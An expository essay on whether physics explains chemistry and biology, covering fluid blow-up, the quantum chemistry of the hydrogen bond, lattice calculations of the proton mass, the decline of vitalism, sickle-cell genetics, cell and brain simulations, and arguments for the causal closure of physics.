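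The flow in OpenAI's construction is a shrinking whirlpool. Fluid spirals in towards an axis, speeding up as a skater does when she pulls in her arms, and then escapes along the axis in both directions. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the radius of the core shrinks roughly as τ^(1/2) and its speed grows slightly faster than τ^(−1/2). When τ has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the core is about 100 times narrower and a little over 100 times faster, but its energy has fallen because so little fluid remains in it. The hard part was joining this core to the calm fluid outside without an infinite force. Small ripples in a ring around the core carry momentum in a way that makes the infinite terms cancel.

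No real fluid can do this. The equations treat the fluid as incompressible and continuous. The first approximation is good only well below the speed of sound, and the second only at scales much larger than the distance a molecule travels between collisions. In air, a vortex whose speed times its width is about equal to the viscosity would reach the speed of sound when it was about 44 nanometres wide. An air molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, so both approximations would already have failed.

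Hard spheres cannot blow up in this way. If there are finitely many and no outside force acts, their total energy is fixed, which limits how fast any sphere can move. Deng and colleagues also note that the spheres' motion continues in exactly one way from every starting state, except for a set of states with probability zero. Leray's generalised fluid solutions can continue past a blow-up, but Albritton, Brué and Colombo have shown that such solutions can differ even with the same starting state and the same force.

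So when the higher-level equation breaks down, the lower-level description can still determine what happens next, which fits reductionism well. Newton's theory shows where Galileo's law of fall begins to fail, and molecular physics shows where the Navier-Stokes equations do. If fluids were perfectly continuous and obeyed these equations exactly, some flows would reach a moment after which the equations might not determine what they do. The blow-up is only modest evidence for reductionism, since physicists already knew that fluids consist of molecules. Particle theories can break down too. Zhihong Xia proved in 1992 that five point masses obeying Newton's law of gravity can fly off to infinity in a finite time.

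### Why atoms form bonds

Chemistry was the emergentists' best example. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the emergentist C. D. Broad argued that nobody could deduce the properties of a compound from its elements, even with complete knowledge of how those elements behave alone and in other compounds. He wrote that nothing known about oxygen apart from hydrogen gave the least reason to suppose that the two would combine at all. On his view, chemists could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying the compound itself.

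This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 1925. Classical physics could not explain why two neutral hydrogen atoms attract each other strongly, or why a third does not join them. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained both facts using Schrödinger's new equation.

They assumed two protons held at a fixed distance, two electrons, and the ordinary electrical forces between them. Suppose electron 1 is on atom a and electron 2 is on atom b, which one can write as a(1)b(2). Because electrons are identical, a(2)b(1) is an equally good description, and quantum mechanics allows two combinations:

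a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1) and a(1)b(2) − a(2)b(1)

The energies of these combinations are

E± = 2E_H + (J ± K)/(1 ± S²)

where E_H is the energy of a single hydrogen atom, J is the electrical energy when each electron stays on its own atom, K is a term that arises because the electrons can trade places, and S measures how much the two atoms' electron clouds overlap. At the distances that matter, K is negative. With the plus sign, the energy therefore has a minimum and the atoms bond. With the minus sign, the atoms repel each other. By Pauli's exclusion principle, the plus sign requires the electrons to have opposite spins. A third hydrogen atom finds no free partner for its electron, so it stays out.

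With its integrals worked out in full, this first attempt gives a bond length of 0.87 ångströms and a bond energy of 3.14 electronvolts, compared with measured values of 0.74 and 4.75. If the electrons could not trade places, the calculated energy would be only about 0.25 electronvolts. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge reached 4.72 electronvolts by using a more flexible description of the electrons.

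By 1968 calculations were accurate enough to cast doubt on a measurement. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated that splitting a hydrogen molecule takes about 0.01 per cent more energy than Gerhard Herzberg had measured. Herzberg measured again, and his new result agreed with theirs. In 2019 Mariusz Puchalski and colleagues calculated this energy for a molecule in its lowest rotating state as 35,999.582820 cm⁻¹ (the unit spectroscopists use), with an uncertainty of 0.000026. Nicolas Hölsch and colleagues measured it as 35,999.582834, with an uncertainty of 0.000011. The two values differ by less than one part in a billion.

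This is a numerical computation, not a proof, since theorists leave out small corrections and estimate their size. It also needs measured inputs, such as the proton's size and the ratio of its mass to the electron's. But physicists can measure these without studying hydrogen molecules, so the inputs belong to the lower level.

Broad's claim about chemistry was false in this case, even if the exclusion principle is itself a law about wholes because it concerns electrons in groups, as a defender of Broad might reply. Broad held that a compound's behavior couldn't be predicted even from knowledge of its components in other wholes. But Wolfgang Pauli had found the principle by studying single atoms, so physicists could have predicted the bond in a hydrogen molecule without ever seeing one. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that the success of quantum mechanics, not any flaw in their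 logic, defeated Broad and his fellow emergentists.

Hydrogen is the easiest molecule to calculate, however, and the amount of computation needed for an exact answer rises steeply with a molecule's size. A table of the quantum state with only ten grid points for each coordinate would need 10⁶ entries for hydrogen's two electrons and 10³⁰ for water's ten. Chemists therefore use approximations. For small molecules such as water, pulling all the atoms apart takes several hundred kilojoules per mole or more, and the best methods typically calculate this energy to within about 1 kilojoule per mole. These methods use no parameters fitted to molecules.

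For larger molecules, chemists often use methods that need less computation but contain parameters fitted to experiment. In 1993 Axel Becke set three numbers in a widely used method by fitting them to measured energies, including those of 56 molecules. Such a method can predict a new molecule well, but its success is weaker evidence that chemistry follows from physics, because the method already relies on chemical data. Most calculations also start by holding the nuclei in place, as Heitler and London did. This step matters for the dispute over whether quantum theory explains molecular shape.

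### The mass of the proton

The proton consists of two up quarks and one down quark, held together by gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Its mass is 938.27 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), but the masses of the three quarks add up to only about 9 MeV, or 1 per cent. Reduction would fail here if it meant adding up the masses of the parts. According to quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, nearly all the rest is the energy of the moving quarks and of the gluon field.

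Physicists cannot solve the theory with pen and paper at these energies. They replace space and time with a grid, use supercomputers to sample the possible states of the quark and gluon fields, and repeat the calculation on finer grids to estimate the result for continuous space. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues obtained a nucleon mass of 936 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 33 MeV. They treated up and down quarks as identical and left out electromagnetism, so their result should be compared with the average of the proton and neutron masses, 939 MeV.

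Unlike the hydrogen calculation, this one used some data from the proton's own level. Nobody can weigh a lone quark, so the team set the quark masses and the overall energy scale using the measured masses of three other composite particles, the pion, the kaon and the Xi. But from those three numbers the team obtained the masses of nine kinds of particle, which agreed with experiment. Adjusting three numbers would be unlikely to give nine correct masses if the theory were wrong.

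In 2015 Szabolcs Borsányi and colleagues calculated the difference in mass between the neutron and the proton, this time including electromagnetism and unequal up and down quark masses. They found that the neutron is heavier by 1.51 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 0.28 MeV. The measured difference is 1.29 MeV. The sign of the difference matters because ordinary hydrogen atoms would not be stable if the proton were sufficiently heavier than the neutron.

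All these calculations assume that the results on finer and finer grids approach a well-defined theory. For decades nobody could prove this even for pure Yang-Mills theory, the simpler theory with gluons but no quarks. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that this theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of outside experts, accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but criticised it for not properly crediting earlier human work. The proof doesn't extend to quarks, so it doesn't cover the proton.

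It also settles only half of the Clay Institute's problem on Yang-Mills theory. The other half, still open in late November 2026, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed, positive amount of energy. Physicists are confident that the gap exists. In 1999 Colin Morningstar and Mike Peardon calculated on a grid that the lightest particle made only of gluons has a mass of about 1,730 MeV, nearly twice that of the proton.

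## How much of biology is explained by chemistry and physics?

Even the smallest cells contain billions of atoms, and nobody derives a cell from the Schrödinger equation. The evidence about reductionism in biology therefore differs in kind from that in physics and chemistry. Biologists trace how particular molecules produce particular features of living things. They can also look for features that no arrangement of molecules seems able to produce, and until the early twentieth century some biologists thought they had found several.

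### The failure of vitalism

Vitalists held that forces unknown to physics and chemistry direct living things. Experimenters could test some versions of this view. If only living bodies could make the substances of life, for example, chemists should fail to make them in a laboratory. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance in urine, from ammonium cyanate. This did not settle the matter, although popular histories often present it as the end of vitalism. Chemists at the time obtained cyanates from animal remains such as horn and blood, so a vitalist could reply that the vital force had already acted in producing the starting material. Hermann Kolbe weakened that reply in 1845 by making acetic acid through reactions that began with carbon and sulphur.

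In the 1890s Max Rubner kept dogs in a calorimeter, a chamber that measures heat, and found that the heat they gave off matched the energy their bodies released from food to within about 1 per cent. If a vital force had been pushing matter around in their bodies, the two figures should have differed. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast cells with sand, pressed out the juice, and found that the juice alone turned sugar into alcohol, although Louis Pasteur had held that only living yeast could ferment sugar.

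The vitalists' best evidence came from embryos. In 1891 Hans Driesch shook apart the first two cells of sea urchin embryos and found that a single cell could grow into a complete but smaller larva. He argued that no machine could be cut in half and leave two whole machines, and concluded that a non-physical agent guides development. Since he thought this agent steered matter without adding energy, Rubner's experiments on dogs were no evidence against it. Driesch's observation was correct, but his argument failed. Each cell carries a full set of genes and responds to chemical signals from its neighbours, so a cell that has lost its neighbour can develop differently. In 1932 embryologists found that even dead tissue grafted into a newt embryo could cause nervous tissue to form, which pointed to a chemical signal.

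By then few working biologists defended vitalism. The philosopher Kitcher argued against reductionism in genetics in *1953 and All That. A Tale of Two Sciences* (1984), but he knew of no major biologist who denied that every biological event is a complex physical event.

### Sickle-cell disease, from DNA to populations

The defeat of vitalism removed a rival to physical explanations of life but didn't provide those explanations. Sickle-cell disease is one of the best cases for seeing how much physics and chemistry can explain, because researchers have traced it from a single letter of DNA up to whole populations.

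Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, has two alpha chains and two beta chains. In the sickle version of the beta gene, one A in the DNA has become a T. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and this change replaces the sixth amino acid in the beta chain, glutamic acid, with valine. Glutamic acid is charged and attracts water, whereas valine is oily. When haemoglobin gives up its oxygen, it changes shape and exposes an oily pocket. The valine of a neighbouring molecule fits into this pocket, and the molecules join into long fibres that make the cell stiff and misshapen. Stiff cells block narrow blood vessels.

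People with one sickle gene and one normal gene are usually healthy, and physical chemistry explains why. Sickle haemoglobin forms fibres only after a delay, which varies inversely with roughly the thirtieth power of its concentration. Diluting it by 10 per cent therefore makes the delay more than twenty times as long. Less than half of a carrier's haemoglobin is the sickle type, so a carrier's red cells normally get back to the lungs for more oxygen before any fibres form.

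This derivation also needs some biology. Kitcher lists three assumptions: that the mutation changes nothing in the body's development except which molecule fills the red cells, that certain chemical conditions hold in the capillaries, and that blocked capillaries have certain effects on the body. He compares them to the planets' positions and speeds, which astronomers need to derive Kepler's laws but can't get from Newton's laws. Reductionists can accept such assumptions if the assumed facts have physical explanations of their own.

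Carriers of the sickle-cell gene are also about 90 per cent less likely than other people to develop severe malaria. The malaria parasite grows poorly in their red cells when oxygen is low, and infected cells tend to sickle, after which the spleen removes them. Researchers still disagree about how much each effect contributes, so this is the least complete part of the explanation.

The resistance explains why such a harmful gene is common. Let q be the proportion of beta genes in a population that are the sickle version, and let p = 1 − q be the proportion that are normal. Set the chance that a carrier survives and reproduces at 1. People with two normal genes have a chance of 1 − s, because of malaria, and people with two sickle genes have a chance of 1 − t, because of the disease. A normal gene shares a body with another normal gene with probability p, so its average success is 1 − ps.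 By the same reasoning, a sickle gene's average success is 1 − qt. Neither version gains on the other when ps = qt, which gives

q = s/(s + t)

If s = 0.15 and t = 0.9, then q = 0.15/1.05, or about 0.14, so about 24 per cent of babies would be carriers and 2 per cent would have the disease. Carrier rates do exceed 20 per cent in some of the most malarial parts of Africa.

The formula contains nothing about haemoglobin or DNA, and it would hold for any gene whose carriers do best, whatever genes were made of. Chemistry matters only through s and t, which also depend on conditions such as malaria and medical care. Without malaria, s is zero and the sickle gene slowly disappears. If medicine lowered t to 0.3 while malaria stayed as deadly, q would rise to about 0.33, even though the DNA and haemoglobin would be the same.

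### Was classical genetics reduced?

The formula belongs to a science of inheritance that developed before anyone knew what genes were. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, T. H. Morgan, who showed that genes lie along chromosomes, said in his Nobel lecture that it made no difference to genetic experiments whether a gene was a material particle or a hypothetical unit. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, many philosophers concluded that molecular genetics had reduced Morgan's science. Kitcher disagreed, arguing that a reduction on Nagel's model needs laws to derive, bridge laws and a derivation that explains something, and that genetics has none of these.

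Classical genetics has few general laws. Under Mendel's second law, different genes pass to offspring independently, but this fails for genes close together on one chromosome. Geneticists could have corrected the law, but they hardly needed to, because they could work out each case by following the chromosomes. According to Kitcher, students of genetics learn to solve problems about family trees rather than deduce theorems from a few laws.

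There is also no molecular definition of "gene". Biologists cannot define genes by length, because genes differ in length and many DNA segments of the same length are not genes. They cannot define a gene as a stretch that the cell copies into RNA either, because some genes serve instead as places where proteins attach. A list of every actual gene would not help, since a law must also cover genes that might have existed.

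Kitcher's most interesting argument is that a molecular derivation would explain less than the account geneticists already have. When a body makes sperm or eggs, its chromosomes line up in pairs, and one member of each pair goes to each new cell. Genes on different pairs are inherited independently because the pairs separate independently. The same pattern of inheritance would result if gravity pulled the pairs apart (an instance of multiple realisability), so describing the actual molecules adds detail that obscures the feature that matters.

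Waters (1990), in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*, argued that philosophers had misjudged the supposed failure to reduce classical genetics to molecular biology, from which they were already drawing lessons about psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that classical and molecular genetics both rely on the principle that differences in genes cause differences in traits. A molecular biologist can therefore explain a classical result by finding the relevant difference in DNA, without defining "gene" in general. In 1990, for example, Madan Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the wrinkled peas in Mendel's experiments have an extra piece of DNA in the gene for an enzyme that builds branched starch. Without the working enzyme, the seeds hold more sugar and take up more water, so they wrinkle when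 they dry.

Waters also denied that molecular detail makes an explanation worse. Sober agrees: "There is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all." The detail becomes essential when the classical pattern fails. Kitcher mentions a gene variant in house mice that reaches 95 per cent of a carrier male's sperm, where Mendel's rules imply 50. Geneticists can detect this exception by counting offspring, but they need molecular detail to explain it. The variant comes with genes whose products make all the male's sperm swim less well, and with another gene that protects the sperm carrying it.

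Kitcher was right that nobody has derived classical genetics from molecular biology the way physicists derive the gas law. But his account of independent inheritance has a mathematical part and a factual part. The mathematical part is that pairs that separate independently yield certain ratios, which follows from probability and needs no support from physics. The factual part is that chromosomes do separate this way, which molecular biologists can explain by how protein fibres attach to chromosomes and pull them. Together, the two parts provide the explanation reductionism requires, even if geneticists have good reason to leave out the proteins when teaching.

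### Explaining by mechanisms

Biologists seldom derive one theory from another. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued in 2000 that biologists instead look for *mechanisms*, meaning parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce some result. In 1993, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson had described how researchers do this by breaking a system into parts, finding out what each part does, and then working out how the parts together produce the behaviour of the whole.

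The nerve impulse is a good example of biology explained by chemistry and physics. When the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane rises far enough, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage further. The sodium channels then close, and potassium ions flow out through other channels and bring the voltage down again. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the impulse with equations whose constants they fitted to measurements on squid nerves. Biologists could explain why equations of that form work only after they later identified the channels.

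Whether this counts as reduction depends on the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcel Weber counts it because the explanation rests on physical and chemical laws, even though it mentions nerve fibres. Marie Kaiser has a stricter standard, under which a reductive explanation must use only lower-level features, stay inside the system, and treat the parts as they behave outside their original setting. Many biological explanations fail that standard. For example, a protein is a chain of amino acids, but many chains fold correctly only with the help of other proteins.

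Some molecular events even appear to be explained by larger structures. The main artery leaving the heart is asymmetrical because, in the embryo, gene activity changes the shape of the arteries, the new shape changes the flow of blood, and the flow changes which genes are active. Kitcher describes a similar sequence in a developing limb, where a gap between cells stops a chemical signal, which keeps certain genes switched off. He concludes that biologists must sometimes explain molecular events this way.

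In practice, biologists must refer to large-scale features such as blood flow and gaps between cells. But blood flow consists of moving molecules, and a gap between cells is determined by where molecules are. In each case, an earlier arrangement of molecules leads to a later one, and biologists describe the earlier arrangement by its large-scale shape because that shape makes the difference to the outcome. Mechanistic explanation is thus a rival to Nagel's model of reduction, but it is compatible with reductionism, which does not require parts to behave in a body as they do in a test tube.

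The philosopher Jason Robert has a better objection. When geneticists disable one gene and watch what goes wrong, they hold the rest of the organism fixed. Their success shows that the gene matters, but not that the rest of the organism is also entirely molecular. To answer him, biologists would have to build the rest of the organism as well.

### Simulating a whole cell

Researchers have begun to simulate the chemistry of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome biologists cut down to 493 genes. The conference abstract *Fundamental Cell Behavior Emerges from Whole Cell Simulations of a Minimal Cell* contrasts the cell with the hydrogen atom, which a small set of equations can describe. No such set describes the cell, but its chemical reactions are few enough to simulate together.

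In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026), Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the complete life cycle of a genetically minimal bacterium in space and time, including its metabolism, the copying and reading of its genes, its growth and its division. Simulating one 105-minute cycle takes six days, according to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), so the simulation runs about 80 times slower than the real cell. ScienceBlog reports that the average doubling time across 50 simulated cycles was within about two minutes of the measured value.

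This is strong evidence that known kinds of reaction are enough to make a simple cell grow and divide, but weaker evidence that anyone can derive a cell from physics, because many of the model's numbers come from cells. An earlier version took reaction rates from databases of laboratory measurements. In the 2026 model, images of real cells constrain growth, and the team used new measurements of cell division and DNA copying both to refine the simulation and to test it. A follow-up paper, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, sets the copying speed at 100 DNA letters a second, based on measurements in a related bacterium. At that speed, two copying machines working in opposite directions around 543,000 letters need about 45 minutes, but nobody calculated the speed itself from the structure of the machine.

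Gaps in knowledge also remain. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* identified 30 genes that the bacterium needs but whose function was unclear. A modeller can include the production of these genes' proteins without knowing what the proteins do.

Other researchers model the cell closer to the level of atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model of the same bacterium at half its usual width, with 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules. The model groups atoms into beads, and the forces between beads are partly fitted to laboratory data. Simulations of this kind typically advance about 20 femtoseconds per step, so one cell cycle would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ steps. For now, chemists can model the cell's molecules in detail or simulate its whole cycle, but not both at once.

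### Simulating a nervous system from its wiring

For animals, modellers usually start from neurons instead of molecules. The brain of an adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2024 researchers published a map of its roughly 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule of adding up its inputs and firing when the total reaches a threshold. They took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier measurements and adjusted only one number, the strength per connection. When they switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They checked predictions about feeding and grooming against real flies, and about nine in ten were correct.

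That is a remarkable result for a model with one adjusted number, though it leaves out hormones and the brain's spontaneous activity. Other models need more fitting. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system with 734 unknown numbers, which they set by training the model to detect motion in films. They did not train it on recordings from neurons, yet its activity agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. In 2025 Sarah Pugliese and colleagues simulated the fly's nerve cord, which controls its legs, and found a circuit of three neurons that can generate a walking rhythm. They drew many of the neurons' properties at random from plausible ranges, because nobody has measured them.

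The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much a wiring diagram can leave out. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues built a simulated worm that zigzags towards food, and they trained the strengths of its connections to match recorded brain activity. The missing information is chemical, so these findings don't support vitalism, but they show that a reduction needs more than a list of which parts are physically connected.

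### Function, selection and surroundings

None of these models represents what a fly's grooming is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. On a common view, pumping is the function because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. If so, a perfect copy of a heart, formed by accident, would pump without having a function. Kitcher raises a similar puzzle about whether atoms that came together by chance in space to form the DNA of a fruit fly gene would be a fly gene. If not, being a gene depends on history as well as structure.

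Natural selection depends on surroundings in the same way. Someone who knew the position of every molecule in a carrier of the sickle-cell gene could not tell whether the gene was an advantage without also knowing whether the local mosquitoes carried malaria.

These examples show that an organism's biology depends partly on things outside it, which reductionists can accept. Mosquitoes are made of molecules, and an evolutionary history consists of births, deaths and the copying of DNA, so a reductionist can include both among the lower-level facts. A stone's weight also depends on the planet beneath it, but it is still a physical property.

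Fitness doesn't appear in any law of physics, so one can still ask where the principle of natural selection comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Rosenberg considers the principle the only candidate for a strict law in biology and holds that it already operates on molecules. The sickle-cell formula suggests a simpler answer, which is that arithmetic determines which version of a gene becomes common once physical causes have determined how often each version survives and gets copied.

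A full derivation becomes less feasible, however, as the relevant surroundings widen. The philosopher David Hull objected that biologists have no molecular description of an organism's total context and may never have one. For most of biology, then, reductionists can still claim only that a derivation is possible in principle, and they would be wrong if something non-physical affected which organisms lived and died.

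## Is physics complete, and what follows if it is?

Each derivation in physics or chemistry covers one kind of case, and nobody will derive a whole organism this way. Reductionists therefore also want an argument that covers everything. The best-known one starts from *causal closure*, the principle that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. If closure is true, no cause outside physics is ever needed to move a molecule.

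### The causal argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whenever a physical event has a sufficient cause, it has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental and biological events have physical effects.
3. These effects do not regularly have two independent sufficient causes.
4. So mental and biological events are physical, or at least nothing over and above the physical.

Suppose a headache leads a woman to reach for an aspirin. Her arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and the neurons fire because of earlier activity in her brain. If closure holds, this physical history is enough to move her arm. But the headache also causes the movement. Either the movement has two separate causes, each enough by itself, as when two bullets reach a man's heart together, or the headache is part of the physical history. It would be strange if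 all deliberate movements had two such causes. In *Explaining Causal Closure*, Justin Tiehen adds that it is hard to imagine what evidence could persuade anyone that they all do, since the extra cause would explain nothing new.

The word "whenever" in the first premise matters. If a nerve signal produced a non-physical headache, which then moved the arm without further help from the brain, the movement would still have a sufficient physical cause, the earlier nerve signal. A loosely worded closure principle would therefore be true even though something non-physical helped cause the movement. Jaegwon Kim's version rules this out by requiring a physical cause at each time at which the event has any cause. E. J. Lowe compares several other versions in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*. If some events happen by chance, closure means that earlier physical conditions fix the chances.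 A mind that made a neuron slightly more likely to fire than physics implies would violate closure just as much as a mind that made it fire.

Interactionist dualists reject the first premise because they think a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Epiphenomenalists reject the second for conscious experience because they think the brain produces it but it has no effects. A few philosophers reject the third and accept that an effect can have two sufficient causes. The argument does not apply to things that cause nothing, such as numbers.

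### How scientists came to accept closure

The idea of closure is fairly new. David Papineau's *Naturalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) divides its history into four stages. In the early seventeenth century, mechanical philosophers held that a body keeps the same velocity until other matter hits it. Leibniz saw that this left no way for Descartes's immaterial mind to move a body. He concluded that mind and body never interact and that God had arranged for them to stay coordinated.

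Newton's physics then removed the obstacle by allowing forces as well as collisions. It set no limit on the kinds of force, so early Newtonians added mental and vital forces to gravity and magnetism.

In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted that energy is conserved. Hermann von Helmholtz used this to argue against vital forces. If a life force could switch off a stone's gravity for a moment, someone could lift the stone without doing any work, let its weight return, and make it do work as it fell. A one-kilogram stone would yield about 10 joules for every metre of height, and the cycle could be repeated without limit, so it would be a perpetual motion machine.

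Helmholtz's argument rules out only forces that come and go freely. A mental force that followed strict laws could still store energy and release it later, as a spring does. Many people in the late nineteenth century believed in something like this, and the phrase "nervous energy" survives from that time.

Physiologists supplied the rest of the evidence in the twentieth century, when they studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that needed forces unknown outside living bodies. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the nerve impulse, for example, contain no special nervous force. Papineau points out that philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism in the same decade, and he thinks they were responding to the science. *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* admires this history but notes that it is quick and sometimes openly speculative. The history still counts against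 the common complaint that physicalism is just a fashion.

### Can the laws of physics prove closure?

Many philosophers argue from energy alone, without appealing to physiology. A soul has no mass or charge, so it has no energy to transfer to the brain. If it moved anything there, energy would appear from nowhere, violating the law of conservation of energy. Daniel Dennett used this argument against dualism in 1991.

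Brian Pitts, a philosopher of physics, thinks that the argument begs the question. Pitts (2020), in *Conservation of Energy*, relies on a theorem that Emmy Noether proved in 1918 and on its converse. Together they imply that energy is conserved wherever the laws stay the same over time, and only there. A soul that acted on a brain would make the equations for that brain vary with time, so energy would not be conserved there. Anyone who insists that it is conserved has already assumed that no soul is acting.

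A child's swing gains energy when a parent pushes it. This doesn't violate conservation of energy, because the law applies to the swing alone only when nobody is pushing it. The comparison with a soul is imperfect, because the parent loses the energy that the swing gains, whereas a soul presumably has none to lose. But Pitts's point survives. The fact that steam engines and refrigerators conserve energy would be good evidence against souls acting on those machines, but not against souls acting on brains.

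Pitts also rejects the fear that physics would collapse if conservation ever failed. Conservation laws apply separately to each small region of space, so energy could appear in brains while stars and laboratory flasks behaved as usual. General relativity makes dualism slightly harder to defend because, according to Pitts, its equations cancel up to four independent outside influences of a simple kind, though they would not cancel any beyond those.

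Koksvik's *Conservation of Energy Is Relevant to Physicalism* defends a revised version of the argument from energy conservation. Pitts himself accepts that interactionism and exact conservation are incompatible, so physiologists could look for violations of conservation, but these could be tiny. Opening one sodium channel in a nerve cell takes roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules of electrical work. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a measurement accurate to within 1 per cent, like Rubner's on his dogs, could miss a discrepancy of 0.2 watts, which is enough to open two billion billion channels every second.

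So calorimeters cannot settle the matter, and Pitts is right that the useful evidence has to come from neuroscience. That evidence is good but incomplete. Physiologists have recorded the currents through single ion channels and found that voltage and chemistry control them, but nobody has followed every channel in the brain of a person making a decision, so closure in the brain is an inference from the cases researchers have studied.

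Tiehen argues in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* that no law of physics could prove closure. He imagines a non-physical substance, "ectoplasm", that is about to stop a rolling billiard ball, and a second one, "prevectoplasm", that stops the ectoplasm first. The ball rolls on exactly as physics predicts, and energy is conserved. Yet without the prevectoplasm the ball would have stopped, so on many accounts of causation the prevectoplasm helped cause the ball to reach the pocket. The example works logically, but it gives no reason to believe in two non-physical substances that cancel out, and Tiehen, a physicalist, doesn't suggest that it does.

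He also has a worry that goes back to Bertrand Russell. The basic equations of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and they relate the state of a whole region to its state at another time. They contain nothing that marks the striking of a match as the cause of the flame. If fundamental physics contains no causes, physicists cannot have observed that all its causes are physical. Papineau answers by restating closure without the word "cause". Earlier physical conditions, together with the laws, determine every physical event or its chances. A separate mind would then have nothing left to determine, and the argument works much as before.

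### Would physicists have found a missing force?

Closure would fail if some unknown particle or force acted on brains or cells. Physicists expect to discover new particles, but the physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that none of them will matter to everyday objects. He starts from what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity.

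The Core Theory is an *effective field theory*, so it has a stated limit. Physicists choose a cutoff energy, and they can describe what happens well below it without knowing what happens above it. Newton's theory of gravity had no stated limit, and astronomers learned where it fails only by observation. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 electronvolts, and a proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 electronvolts of kinetic energy. Carroll puts the everyday limit at 10⁹ electronvolts, even including the nuclear reactions in the Sun.

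The theory could still be wrong about everyday matters in two ways. The known fields might behave differently from what physicists think, or there might be extra fields. Carroll uses the cutoff to argue against the first possibility. The effects of any further terms in the equations should shrink as the energy falls. In a chemical reaction at 10 electronvolts, ten billion times below the cutoff, these terms should change the result by at most about one part in ten billion, unless their coefficients are unexpectedly large.

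His answer to the second uses a property of quantum field theory called *crossing symmetry*. Suppose an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron. The same mathematics, with the collision diagram turned on its side, describes an electron and its antiparticle destroying each other and producing an X and an anti-X. A collider can therefore make any particle that can affect ordinary matter.

Physicists at CERN looked for such particles by measuring how quickly the Z boson decays, since every light particle that a Z can turn into speeds up its decay. Their result, expressed as a number of kinds of neutrino, was 2.9840, with an uncertainty of 0.0082. The three known kinds account for this, and a fourth would have raised it to about 4. So there is no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ electronvolts that interacts with known matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so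 weakly that, although trillions pass through a person every second, only about one hits an atom in a lifetime.

Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these would have to be rare, because astronomers would have noticed if their total mass exceeded that of dark matter. For particles with a mass of 10¹¹ electronvolts, that limit allows about three per litre, or about four in a human brain.

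That leaves a new force too weak to show up in collisions between single particles but noticeable when added up over many, as gravity is. Experimenters have looked for one by measuring the pull between objects of different composition. At distances over a tenth of a millimetre, any such force must be weaker than gravity, which pulls two people standing a metre apart together with about the weight of a small grain of sand. At a thousandth of a millimetre, the limits allow a force a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

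Within its range, Carroll's argument rules out many things, including a life force that works like a physical field and any influence of the planets on a newborn's character. He makes no claims about black holes or the early universe, and dark matter and quantum gravity remain open problems. He also doesn't think that knowing the Core Theory helps much with psychology or economics.

The weak point of Carroll's argument is that crossing symmetry applies to quantum fields, and a dualist's soul is not a quantum field. Carroll acknowledges that he assumes a wholly physical world. His argument therefore rules out a further physical ingredient in the brain, but it cannot rule out a nonphysical influence there.

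Carroll addresses this gap in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. He concedes that existing data do not strictly exclude new laws that apply only to complex arrangements of particles, because colliders test only a few particles at a time. But in quantum field theory, what a field does at a point depends only on the fields at that same point, so an electron obeys the same equations in a rock and in a brain. An electron that responded to the complexity of the brain around it would break this rule. There is also little reason to expect a breakdown in brains, which are nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. They contain fewer than one particle for every 100,000 volumes the size of an electron's Compton wavelength, a natural unit of length for quantum effects. In a blog post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll asks those who think that consciousness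 changes how matter moves to write down the changed equations. This demand is fair, and as far as the evidence goes, nobody has met it.

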